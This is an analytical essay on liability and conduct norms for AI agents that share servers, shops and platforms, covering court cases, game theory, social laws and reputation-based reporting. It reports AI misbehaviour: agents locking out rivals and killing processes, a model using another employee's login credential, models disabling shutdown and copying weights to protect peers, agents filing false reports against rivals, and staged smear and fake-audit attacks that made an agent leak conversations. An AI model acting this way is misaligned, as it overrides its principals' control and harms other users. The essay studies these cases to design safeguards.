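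In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent, Comet, out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She accepted that customers had given Comet permission but found that Amazon had not. About a week later, the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold, so Comet could continue shopping there. Neither ruling finally decided the case, and later rulings may have changed the position.

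If a customer's consent is enough, a shop can't keep out an agent that is insecure or makes costly mistakes, except by blocking the customer too. If the shop's consent is also necessary, it can force Beth to use its own assistant, which may favour the products that earn the shop most. Competition law could limit that power. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant firm may abuse its position by refusing to let another company's app work with a platform it built for outside developers.

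Amazon's claim also depends on the fact that it owns the site. Even if Amazon won completely, the ruling would not allow Beth's agent to block Amal's, since both agents are visitors there.

### Who answers when nobody gave the order?

An AI agent is not a legal person and can't own money, pay damages or go to prison, so a court has to find a human or a company responsible. In law, an "agent" is normally a person who acts for another, and an employer is usually liable for wrongs that employees commit at work. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in this sense.

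Companies have failed to avoid liability by blaming their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They aren't automatically liable, because the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

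Intent is harder to establish, because the hacking laws depend on what a person intended or knew. An agent may write that it will kill a rival's process to get more memory, which would be damning if a human had written it. But if Amal never considered that his agent might do this, a prosecutor can't simply treat the agent's plan as Amal's intent.

The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) offers a partial solution. Two trading programs had made a deal at an absurd price, and Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer of one of them had known and expected when writing it. That approach suits a program that always does the same thing in the same situation, but it works less well for a language model, whose developers don't write its individual decisions and had probably never heard of Beth.

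Courts can avoid part of this difficulty by asking what a person should have prevented. *Recklessness* in English criminal law means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. *Negligence*, which is mostly a basis for civil claims, requires only that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Anthropic's published reports of agents killing processes make it harder for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour, especially if the company gave its agents administrator rights on a shared machine.

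In *VM Remonts* (2016), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could be liable for price-fixing by an outside contractor if the company could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and was prepared to accept the risk. The contractor was human, but a court could reason similarly about an AI agent that a company leaves to negotiate alone.

Responsibility may also fall on the business that built a product on the model, or on the model's developer. Anthropic requires such businesses to accept its usage policies and take responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. That arrangement divides responsibility between the companies, but it can't take away Beth's claims, because she never agreed to it. The American hacking law does give developers some protection, because nobody can bring a civil claim under it for negligent software design.

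### One killed process, step by step

Suppose Amal and Beth run separate businesses and rent accounts on the same server from a hosting company. Amal tells his agent to finish a sales forecast by morning. The agent finds that Beth's process is using most of the memory. A mistake in the server's settings lets the agent end other customers' processes, and it ends hers. Beth spends $1,500 recovering her data and loses $4,000 in sales while her service is down.

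The act was almost certainly unauthorised. The hosting company had the right to decide who could end Beth's process, and a faulty setting does not count as the company's consent. The act also caused damage as American law defines it, because it made a program unavailable.

To sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Beth would usually need at least $5,000 in qualifying losses within a year. Her losses total $5,500, which is enough only if the lost sales count. They probably would, because the Act includes revenue lost to an interruption of service. Her larger problem is that Amal didn't intend any damage. A prosecution under the Act or the EU directive would probably fail for the same reason. A British prosecutor could rely on recklessness, but would have to show that Amal knew of the risk and knew that such an act would be unauthorised.

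Beth would also struggle to prove interference with her contracts if Amal had never heard of her or her customers. Competition law doesn't help her, because Amal has no market power and made no agreement with a competitor.

A negligence claim against Amal is more promising, but American and English courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss when nobody has suffered injury or property damage. Courts differ on whether lost data counts as property. A claim against the model's developer would meet similar difficulties. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover destroyed data. They exclude data used for professional purposes, so Beth could perhaps recover compensation for family photos but not for her business records.

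That leaves the hosting company, which has a contract with Beth. It should have kept its customers' processes apart, although its terms may limit what it has to pay her. It could then make a claim against Amal if he had promised the company not to disturb other customers.

Small changes to what Amal did would alter his position considerably:

| What Amal did | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Had no warning and took sensible precautions | Criminal liability very unlikely; a negligence claim would be weak |
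| Gave the agent wide powers without checking what it could reach | Criminal liability still unlikely; a negligence claim would be stronger |
| Knew the agent had killed other customers' processes and ran it again unchanged | Possibly reckless under the UK Act; a strong case that he was careless |
| Told the agent to end Beth's process | Probably intentional damage under all three computer laws |

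The developers' rules are easier to apply here than the law, because they address the agent's choice directly. Under Anthropic's constitution, the agent shouldn't have caused this harm on its own initiative, whatever Amal knew. It could have told him that the server was short of memory and asked whether he wanted to contact the hosting company or rent a larger machine.

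## Why should an agent hold back, and when may it stop another agent?

The law and developers' documents already forbid much of what the agents in Anthropic's server experiment did to each other. An agent also needs to know the reasons behind a non-interference norm to apply it to cases that no rule covers. There are at least three reasons: the agent's principal may have had no right to order the interference, the agent may have misread the situation, and agents that fight usually leave all their owners worse off.

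### Amal can't hand over a right he doesn't have

An agent's permission to act for Amal comes from Amal. He may end his own processes and spend his own money, so he can let an agent do these things for him. He has no right to end Beth's process, so he can't give his agent that right, whatever he writes in its instructions.

An agent that is able to do something can easily overlook whether its user has the authority to permit it. The system card for Mythos 5 describes an automated audit in which Anthropic had the model submit a code change on a machine that blocked the usual tool "due to security concerns". The model found another employee's login credential, noted in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway to submit the change. The user who asked for the change had no right to lend the model that credential, because it belonged to someone else.

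This argument doesn't depend on consequences, so it applies even if Amal's and Beth's agents will never meet again and nobody would find out. But it covers only things Amal may not do himself. He may send requests to a public shop, for example, and his agent can't work out from this argument how many are too many. The argument also doesn't resolve cases where several principals have authority over the same thing, as the three users in the migration experiment apparently had over the backend. And Amal has some rights against Beth's agent, such as the right to remove it from his own storage, so the argument permits some interference.

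### Most suspected attacks may be accidents

All the models in the migration experiment quickly mistook conflicting orders for deliberate obstruction. An agent that often makes this mistake will mostly act against innocent agents, even if it is also good at spotting real attacks.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 collisions between agents are attacks and the rest are accidents. Amal's agent recognises 4 of the 5 attacks, but also mistakes 38 of the 95 accidents for attacks. If it shuts down the other agent whenever it suspects an attack, 4 of its 42 shutdowns are correct. If each correct shutdown saves Amal $500 and each mistaken one costs somebody else $1,000, the agent saves him $2,000 and costs other people $38,000.

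Asking first would help a lot. If a message to the other agent cleared up nine in ten of the false alarms, about 4 would remain, and the agent's suspicions would be right about half the time. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) gives some evidence that messages have this effect. In its repeated games, random noise sometimes changed an agent's intended move. After both sides had defected, one type of agent went back to cooperating with a probability of 0.09 when it couldn't exchange messages and 0.22 when it could, though even then it usually didn't. The paper's explanation for the increase is that an agent can safely forgive only if it can tell an honest mistake from exploitation.

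The strength of the argument from error depends on what the agent wants to do. Ignoring Beth's messages for a minute does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so weak evidence is enough. Deleting her files requires much stronger evidence. Shapira and colleagues warn that agents' small conceptual mistakes can grow into "irreversible system-level actions". If agents become much better at recognising attacks, the argument from error will weaken, but the argument from authority won't.

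### When restraint pays

Amal's and Beth's agents share a server, and each can hold back or try to disable the other. In the table, Amal's payoff comes first and Beth's second.

| | Beth's agent holds back | Beth's agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amal's agent holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Amal's agent attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agents meet only once, attacking is better for Amal whatever Beth's agent does. He gets 4 instead of 3 if it holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if it attacks. The same is true for Beth. So if both agents reason this way, they both attack, and Amal and Beth get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both agents had held back.

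Now suppose they keep meeting, and each holds back until the other attacks, after which it attacks for good. Let *w* be the weight of the next meeting compared with the present one. It is lower if the agents may never meet again or if their owners care less about later results. An agent that always holds back earns:

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

An agent that attacks at once earns 4 now and 1 in every later meeting:

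4 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Holding back is at least as good as attacking if 3 ≥ 4(1 − *w*) + *w*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/3. If *w* is one half, an agent earns 6 by holding back and 5 by attacking. If *w* is one quarter, it earns 4 by holding back and about 4.33 by attacking.

One third is a low threshold, but it applies only if the agents recognise each other and the victim recovers. If Amal's agent can come back under a new name, Beth's can't hold the earlier attack against it, and *w* is effectively zero. If an attack shuts Beth out for good, it might bring Amal 4 in every later meeting, and then holding back never leaves Amal better off. Beth is therefore least protected in this game against the most thorough attacks, unless she can send another agent or get the server's owner to step in.

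The threshold is more useful for deciding how agents should act than for predicting their behavior, because actual models don't seem to follow this arithmetic closely. *CoopEval* (2026), a test of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, found that repeated play helped, but that the likelihood of further rounds made little difference. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), by contrast, cooperation declined as the game neared its end.

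A developer has a reason to build agents that hold back even in anonymous meetings. If Amal's and Beth's agents run on the same model and tend to choose alike, the realistic outcomes are 3 each if both hold back or 1 each if neither does. Anthropic uses a similar argument for honesty in Claude's constitution, which describes Claude as being in "an unusually repeated game" because it deals with so many people. But the developer's reason doesn't give Amal a selfish reason to use a restrained agent, particularly if Beth's agent comes from another company.

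### Rules that leave every agent room to work

Agents that fight in the single-meeting game would do better if they had all agreed beforehand not to attack. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) develops this idea for robots that move around the same building but have different programmers. No single programmer can plan every robot's movements. Without common rules, the robots may have to negotiate at every step, or they may overwhelm a central controller with requests. A *social law* restricts what all the robots may do, which prevents most conflicts. For instance, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two collide head-on.

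A law is called *useful* if it lets each agent get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. An agent should have enough freedom to reach its own goals, but "not enough freedom to foil those of others".

A good traffic law for robots does more than prevent collisions. One law makes every robot follow a single winding route through the whole grid. No robots collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot needs 9,999 moves to return to the square it has just left. A better law sets up one-way lanes and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. Robots can then take nearly the shortest route, provided that each can detect others one square away.

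"Never end a process you didn't start" is a plausible social law for a shared server. It isn't useful on its own, because Beth's process could take all the memory and leave Amal's agent with no lawful way to finish. Adding a limit on each customer's memory would solve that. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) argue for choosing the useful law that restricts agents least, so that they can adapt when their goals or abilities change. This favours a narrow non-interference norm, which would forbid an agent from locking Beth's agent out but let it find the shoes faster than hers does.

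Some goals are incompatible under any law. If a backend can run in only one language, and one agent wants Rust, another Go and a third TypeScript, no law can guarantee that all three succeed. A law can guarantee each agent a chance to buy the last pair of shoes, but somebody still has to decide how to choose between agents that both try.

A social law also works only if agents obey it. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objects that the approach assumes designers control all the agents, when an agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else obeys. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) accepted that following some laws may be irrational when each agent has a different designer. He called a law *stable* if no agent can improve its guaranteed result by breaking it while the other obeys. "Hold back" is not stable when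 the server game is played once, because breaking it raises an agent's payoff from 3 to 4. It would become stable if attacking also always brought a penalty of more than 1. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still lists the assumption that agents always obey as an urgent problem for the field.

### What if the other agent attacks anyway?

Unconditional restraint is easy to exploit. If Beth's agent learns that Amal's never responds to attacks, it can attack at every meeting and earn 4 points each time while Amal gets nothing. Amal loses less with *conditional restraint*, in which Amal's agent starts by holding back and stops only after an attack. In the server game, if Beth's agent keeps attacking, Amal earns 1 point less at the first meeting than by attacking from the start, and the same amount after that.

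Instead of attacking back, Amal's agent could refuse to deal with Beth's agent, which would leave each of them earning 1 by working alone. If the refusal is permanent, Beth's agent does at least as well by holding back when the next meeting counts at least one third as much as this one, the same threshold as under the threat of endless attack. A temporary refusal leaves more room for honest mistakes but deters a little less. The next meeting must count at least about 0.37 times as much as this one if the refusal lasts two meetings, and at least half as much if it lasts one.

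Refusal fails if the attacker wants the other agent to leave. If Beth's agent gets the whole server when Amal's withdraws, withdrawing rewards the attack. Amal's agent should then protect its own work, for instance by restoring its files from a backup, and report the attack to someone who can stop Beth's agent, such as the hosting company or Beth herself, who may not know what her agent is doing.

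An agent that holds back only while others do should also give an agent that defects a way to restore cooperation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* tested this in a game where each agent picks a quantity, and a higher one helps that agent at the other's expense. When one player was made to raise its quantity to 5.625, the other raised its own to 5. When the first player cut its quantity to 2.5 in the next round, the other returned to a cooperative 3.75. The paper calls this cut an apology. As a real concession, it is harder to fake than a message. In *CoopEval*, agents were much less forgiving and defected 80–100% of the time against players that had defected in the previous round. But one well-designed proposal, especially a contract, was often enough to get every agent to cooperate. So Amal's agent has good reason to offer terms early, before any agent has defected.

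A more basic objection is that an agent works for Amal, and its restraint may cost him money. Loyalty does rule out some kinds of restraint. Amal's agent shouldn't let Beth have the last pair of shoes because she seems to need them more, unless Amal would want that. But we don't usually think an accountant is disloyal for refusing to forge a competitor's signature. Amal can expect his agent to use every right he has skillfully and persistently, but he can't reasonably complain that it didn't use Beth's rights too. He may also benefit from his agent's restraint, because he would have to deal with the consequences of any attack it made.

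People are slow, so an agent that asks them about every conflict would be nearly useless. Shoham and Tennenholtz saw the same danger in having robots constantly appeal to a central controller. General rules should settle ordinary conflicts, so that people receive only the disputes those rules can't resolve. An agent that does need to ask should ask early. Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task if it can, because an abandoned task may do more harm than one that is finished or never begun. For example, an agent that finds signs of another team's work on a server should ask before it replaces anything.

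### When may an agent stop another?

In some cases restraint would be a mistake. The hosting company may order an agent to shut down Beth's process, Beth's agent may be deleting Amal's files, or another agent may be about to do serious harm to strangers. Exceptions for these cases need limits, because an agent that wrongly thinks it is under attack will also believe that it qualifies. Five tests cover the main dangers:

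| Test | What the agent should ask |
|---|---|
| Authority | Has someone with the right to decide permitted this, and can I check? |
| Necessity | Would anything milder work in time? |
| Proportion | Is the harm I would prevent clearly greater than the harm I would cause? |
| Reversibility | Can the other principal get back what they had? |
| Disclosure | Will I promptly tell the people affected what I did and why? |

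**Orders from the owner of the resource.** If the hosting company tells its agent to shut down Beth's process because she hasn't paid, the agent has strong authority to do so, though her contract may limit it. The necessity test is easier to meet because the company doesn't need an emergency to justify the shutdown. The agent should still save Beth's data if it can and tell her what happened.

The hard part is checking that the order is genuine, since anyone who wants Beth's agent gone has a reason to fake a message from the company. Anthropic's automated audits scored each model over about 2,900 investigations, including on whether it treated claims of permission as verified when it could not verify them. Mythos 5 did slightly worse on this than Mythos Preview. Before disabling anything, an agent should confirm the order through a channel the sender doesn't control, such as the company's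 administration page.

Suppose Beth's agent is deleting Amal's customer orders, costing him about $200 a minute. If Amal's agent can remove her agent's access to the orders, it should do that and no more, since the orders are Amal's and he may decide who can change them. If it can't, and the hosting company takes ten minutes to answer, Amal would lose about $2,000. If his agent can briefly pause Beth's process without ending it, and this costs her $50, the pause seems to pass the tests of proportion and reversibility.

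The weakest part of the case for pausing Beth's process is whether Amal's agent has the authority to do it. Most people accept that someone may use limited force to protect their property when help can't arrive in time, and Amal could delegate such a right to his agent. But American hacking law has no explicit exception for striking back, so Amal might still be liable. His agent should therefore pause the process only as a last resort, contact him and the company at once, and let the process resume when either of them has secured the orders.

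The attack also has to be happening now. If it ended an hour ago, disabling Beth's agent protects nothing. If it hasn't started, Amal's agent has to predict what Beth's agent intends, and the models in the migration experiment were badly wrong about other agents' intentions.

**Serious harm to other people.** If Amal's agent sees another agent begin to erase a clinic's patient records, it should first warn the clinic and the server's owner. It has even less authority to step in than it would in defending Amal, because Amal doesn't own the records and nobody at the clinic has asked for the agent's help. To make up for that, any action it takes must be necessary and in proportion to the harm. It should pause the other agent only if the evidence is very strong, the harm would be grave and nobody can respond in time.

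Claude's constitution advises similar caution about independent action, for reasons that apply here. Claude often sees only part of a situation, may be unable to check what it has heard, and may be the target of a deception meant to provoke a harmful intervention. The agent that seems to be erasing records might be deleting duplicates on the clinic's orders. A competitor could also fake a theft so that Amal's agent shuts down Beth's.

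Some models already act on behalf of strangers. Anthropic says that in rare cases Mythos 5 tried to email a company's board or the American financial regulator when it suspected fraud, and that even more rarely it leaked sensitive information to public channels. A report to the right person is usually better than disabling another agent, because a human can look into it before anyone loses anything, but a public leak can't be taken back.

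This exception permits an agent to intervene but does not require it to look for wrongdoing. If it did, agents would have to watch each other constantly and would make more mistakes.

### Are traps for hostile agents acceptable?

Amal might prefer to prepare his defences in advance. His agent could put a fake file called "passwords" in his storage and alert him whenever anyone opens it. This decoy misleads intruders, but it seems acceptable because Amal may store what he likes in his own space and an innocent visitor loses nothing. However, harmless programs can also set off the alert. If a backup program and a search tool open the file 40 times a month and an intruder opens it once, Amal gets 40 false alarms.

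Now suppose opening the file triggers a program that ends the visitor's process. The same 40 innocent visits would cause 40 shutdowns, and one victim could be the hosting company's backup agent. The trap can't check whether an attack is under way or choose a milder response. Amal's right to control his storage doesn't include a right to damage the programs of everyone who enters it. A hidden trap also fails the disclosure test, because a warning would defeat its purpose.

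The scripts in the migration experiment that killed competing processes on a loop had the same fault. Whoever writes such a script decides once that a rival is hostile, and the script keeps killing the rival's processes even after the rival has stopped, apologised or finished a different task.

Another kind of trap is text addressed to agents, such as a hidden instruction on a web page for any agent reading it to delete its files. This is worse than a program that only ends a process, because it does damage on a machine that the trap's owner has no right to touch. An agent may also pass the text on to others, as happened with the relay message on Microsoft's internal platform.

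A trap that only wastes time is harder to judge. A shop could generate endless useless pages in a part of its site that its robots.txt file tells crawlers to avoid. The shop owns the pages, has given notice, and harms mainly those who ignored it. But the wasted work still costs the crawlers' owners money, so the shop should prefer to block unwanted crawlers if it can. It shouldn't put such pages where a customer's agent might reach them through an ordinary link.

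### Protecting agents from their own operators

Agents can also be too reluctant to let anyone stop another agent. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and UC Santa Cruz, who call this behavior *peer preservation*.

The researchers tested seven models from American and Chinese companies. Each worked for a fictional AI company and had to assess another model or manage the server that held the other model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the tested model did its job faithfully, the company would shut down the other model. Nobody told the tested models to prevent this. All seven sometimes resisted the shutdown, even when the records showed the other model had been uncooperative. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to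 another server.

Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials. In one case it was supposed to move only recent files, so it changed the date on the weights file to make it qualify. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do work that would lead to the shutdown, calling it "unethical" and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

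*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiments with five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team ran Gemini 3 Flash again, its results had changed too, so the 99.7% figure may not apply to the model people use today.

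To test whether models were loyal to other AIs in particular, the replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, protection was about as strong for the human as for the AI. This makes special solidarity among AIs less likely and fits better with an exaggerated idea of harm, one of several explanations the original team considered. The models usually weren't confused about their instructions, either. When Kimi K2.5 copied weights without permission, it nearly always acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and justified the copying.

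The models in these tests belonged to one fictional company, so the results don't show how an agent would treat a stranger's agent. But they show why a non-interference norm should protect principals rather than the agents themselves. When Beth decides to switch off her own agent, she is exercising the control the norm is meant to protect, so an agent that stops her is interfering with her.

Secretly changing a date or a score therefore fails the tests of authority and disclosure. Haiku's open refusal was much less harmful, because the company knew about it and could carry out the shutdown another way. An agent may point out that a shutdown would destroy a customer's unsaved work, but then whoever controls the agent decides.

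### Judging the three-language migration

The five tests give fairly clear results for most of what the agents in the migration experiment did.

| Action | Authority | Necessity | Proportion | Reversibility | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locking the others' accounts | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes if the agent soon restores access | Fails unless it tells the users |
| Killing rival processes on a loop | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails if work is lost | Fails |
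| Disguising code as another agent's | Fails | Fails | Fails | Doubtful, since the wrong agent may suffer | Fails |
| Pausing its own work and asking a human | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

None of the exceptions seems to excuse the attacks. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the backend's owner ordered the lockouts. A rival that deployed its own version was following conflicting orders, not attacking. Once agents began to kill each other's processes, an agent could justifiably have defended itself by restarting its own process or briefly stopping a script that kept killing it, but malware that copied itself went far beyond that.

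The best argument for a lockout came from the Mythos Preview agent that feared endless redeployment would make the live system unusable. If it had paused only its own work, the other two agents would have kept fighting, so arguably somebody had to stop them. But an agent worried about the system could propose a freeze on all deployments, including its own, and call a human. If nobody answered and the system was about to fail, a short freeze might pass the tests. Locking out only its rivals would protect the system but also let the agent win, which is a good reason to distrust its argument.

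It is harder to judge the runs in which the agents held a speed contest and the losers gave up their users' migrations. The agents needed nobody's permission for the part of the settlement that ended the sabotage, because none of the users had a right to sabotage the others' work.

The choice of language, however, needed the users' consent, because an order to carry out a migration isn't permission to abandon it. A lawyer may negotiate a settlement but normally needs the client's consent to accept it, even if refusing would be foolish. Likewise, the agents could run the contest and send the results to all three users as a recommendation. Until the users decided, the agents could leave the original Python backend running and keep all three new versions.

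Agents don't have to ask their users about every concession. The Go agent could rename a file to suit the others, because its user almost certainly wouldn't care. If the users had told their agents to settle any conflict as they thought best, the agents would have had the authority to hold the contest. And if nobody could reach the users while the live system was failing, the agents could reasonably adopt the winning version temporarily, as long as they told the users and kept a way to undo it.

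## Can platforms and other agents enforce restraint?

In the server game, a penalty of more than one point for attacking would make restraint the better choice, provided that it always reached attackers and never reached anyone else. Real penalties miss some attackers and hit some innocent agents. Suppose a penalty costs *P* points and falls on an attacker with probability *q* and on an innocent agent with probability *r*. Holding back then pays better if:

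(*q* − *r*) × *P* > 1

If a platform catches half of all attackers and wrongly punishes 10% of innocent agents, the penalty has to be above 2.5 points to deter attacks. If it wrongly punishes 45% of innocent agents instead, the penalty has to be above 20 points. If it punishes both groups equally often, no penalty is large enough, because behaving well doesn't make an agent less likely to be punished.

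### Agents as informants

A platform can't easily watch everything that thousands of agents do, but rival agents see a lot of it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested whether a platform could rely on agents to report each other, using three simulated settings in which agents competed.

In the first, agents wrote marketing posts for different products and earned a point for each vote from 64 simulated users. In the second, chatbot services met in pairs and answered the same request. Five simulated users chose between the answers, and the service with more votes won a point. In the third, agents fished a lake that began with 3,000 fish. The fish bred, but the stock could collapse if the agents caught too many. Each setting had rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's ban on deceptive advertising. A run lasted 15 rounds, and agents could report each other for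 breaking the rules.

Half of the agents in each run were misaligned. In one version, the researchers had trained these agents on harmful advice and insecure code, both unrelated to marketing or fishing, and then told them to follow the rules like the other agents. In three others, they gave a model hostile instructions, ranging from winning at all costs to openly abusing the reporting system.

### How reporting became a weapon

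The simplest rule removed every agent that another agent reported, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents with the harmful training filed many false reports, and the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones (*r* was almost as high as *q* in the formula above).

Nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports. Some of them wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, which none of the good agents did. A few also threatened rivals or tried to get other agents to file reports. The researchers found the same pattern with a different model. Agents filed false reports at about the same rate in markets with 16 competitors as in markets with 64.

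In the fishery, agents with the same training mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt think the reason is self-interest. A marketing agent gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not, because that competitor's votes become available. A fishing agent gains most when an agent that overfishes is removed, because overfishing leaves fewer fish for everyone. Even a misaligned agent therefore had a reason to report accurately.

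But this protection is fragile. Agents instructed to win aggressively filed false reports in the fishery too, and within three rounds most of the fleet was gone. A platform can't assume that agents will report honestly just because honesty would benefit them.

Some of the reports counted as false were probably true. A report counted as false if a language model, GPT-5-mini, had found no violation by the reported agent. The researchers compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with those of a more expensive judge, and the two agreed on 81–89% of agents. Where they differed, GPT-5-mini tended to miss violations rather than flag ones that weren't there. That could inflate the number of false reports, but it doesn't explain why misaligned agents wrote about using reports to remove competitors.

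### Checking reports and punishing liars

Under a rule called Checked, the platform uses a small language model to check each report before acting on it. The model examines the reported agent's recent actions and the reporter's stated reason, and the platform removes the agent only if the model is confident that the agent broke a rule. This worked better than the simplest rule in nearly every test, but there was still no penalty for lying. An agent whose report was rejected could file another in the next round, and the platform had to run another check.

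Repeated checks also endanger innocent agents, because the checking model makes mistakes. If each check had a 5% chance of wrongly condemning an innocent agent, and errors were independent, an innocent agent that rivals reported ten times would have about a 40% chance of removal (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Under another rule, Backfire, the platform removes the reporter if the check finds no violation. That deters liars, but the penalty is the same for an honest mistake as for repeated lies. The platform can also remove an agent that reported a real violation because the checking model missed it.

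### A reputation for every reporter

Ye and Steinhardt's better rules judge a reporter by its whole record. In RepVote, each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that checks have confirmed, and *f* is the number they have rejected. A new agent has a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports a rival, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to the rival's *suspicion score*, and it runs a check once that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check on its own. After one rejected report, its reputation falls to 1/2, so its next report can trigger a check only in combination with other reports about the same rival.

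But an agent can earn the right to lie. If it files two accurate reports for every false one, its reputation never has to fall below 2/3. The second version, EscRepVote, prevents this by making each false report more costly than the one before:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

The factor of 3 makes even the first false report count three times as much as an accurate one. The second counts six times as much and the third nine times.

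| False reports so far | Reputation under RepVote, with no accurate reports | Reputation under EscRepVote, with no accurate reports | Accurate reports needed to get back to 2/3 under RepVote | Accurate reports needed under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 20 | 330 |

Under RepVote, an agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones and still keep its reputation at 2/3 or above. Under EscRepVote, it can include only nine. A fixed penalty of three times the normal amount would allow 42.

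Under either rule, an agent that lies loses only influence and stays on the platform unless somebody reports it for breaking another rule. An honest agent that makes one mistake therefore loses much less than it would under Backfire.

Over many reports, however, honest mistakes add up. If checks reject one in ten of an honest agent's reports, its reputation under EscRepVote is about 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000, so the agents that report most would eventually have almost no influence. This hardly matters in a run of 15 rounds. A permanent platform would need to let old mistakes expire, but a dishonest agent could then wait for its record to clear before lying again.

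### How well the repair worked

At the same rate of rightful removals, the best rule removed about half as many good agents as the simplest rule. To compare the rules across a whole run, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of rule-breakers removed against the share of rule-followers removed. Each rule's score is the area under this curve divided by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance and higher is better. The table gives the scores for the agents with harmful training.

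| Rule | What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | The platform removes the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | It removes the target if a check finds a violation | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | As Checked, but it removes the reporter if the check finds none | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | It runs a check once the reporters' reputations add up to enough | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
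| EscRepVote | As RepVote, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. In eight of them it also needed less checking than Checked. Backfire did worse than chance among the chatbots, but it was the best rule in all three settings when the bad agents had explicit orders to abuse reports. Backfire soon removes agents that lie constantly. A platform rarely knows in advance which kind of bad agent it will face, which is a good reason to prefer EscRepVote, since it had no disastrous result.

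Small differences in these scores don't mean much. In the marketing setting, EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight runs but 3.40 in a separate four-run comparison. The gap between the simplest rule and EscRepVote is probably real, since it appears in every setting, but the ranking of the better rules is less certain.

The fixed share of bad agents matters more. Suppose a rule removes 60% of bad agents and 10% of good ones. With 50 bad agents and 50 good ones, it removes 30 bad agents and 5 good ones. With 5 bad agents and 95 good ones, it removes 3 bad agents and 9 or 10 good ones, so most of the removals are wrong. Fewer bad agents would also file fewer false reports, which should help, but honest mistakes and errors by the checking model would remain.

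Real agents also don't divide neatly into good and bad, and real users may not vote as simulated ones do. A clever attacker might try to mislead the checking model with its report, for instance by giving a persuasive but false justification. Ye and Steinhardt didn't test that. They suggested gentler penalties, such as slowing an agent down or temporarily suspending it. These would make wrongful punishment less harmful but would also deter less.

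### Rumours, fake witnesses and messengers

In its 2026 trial with agents of different users, Microsoft Research staged attacks on the working reputation system of an internal platform. An agent's reputation there depends on how other agents vote on its posts. In a smear campaign, the attacker got one agent to post a made-up warning about a second agent, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents invented their own evidence, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

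The attacker never posted anything, so its reputation was never at risk. EscRepVote would have lowered the reputation of the agent that posted the warning, even though that agent's principal had neither written nor approved it. But a rule that checks the target's behaviour before punishing it should be harder to fool than one that counts votes, because 42 agents can repeat a claim without adding any evidence.

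In another attack, one person controlled three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account told an agent about the same fake audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. One agent got all three messages within eight seconds and replied with a summary of its private conversations with five other agents. It had asked for confirmation, as a careful agent might, but the attacker controlled every source it could ask. Some agents refused, including one that replied that several accounts making the same claim did not prove they had the authority to ask.

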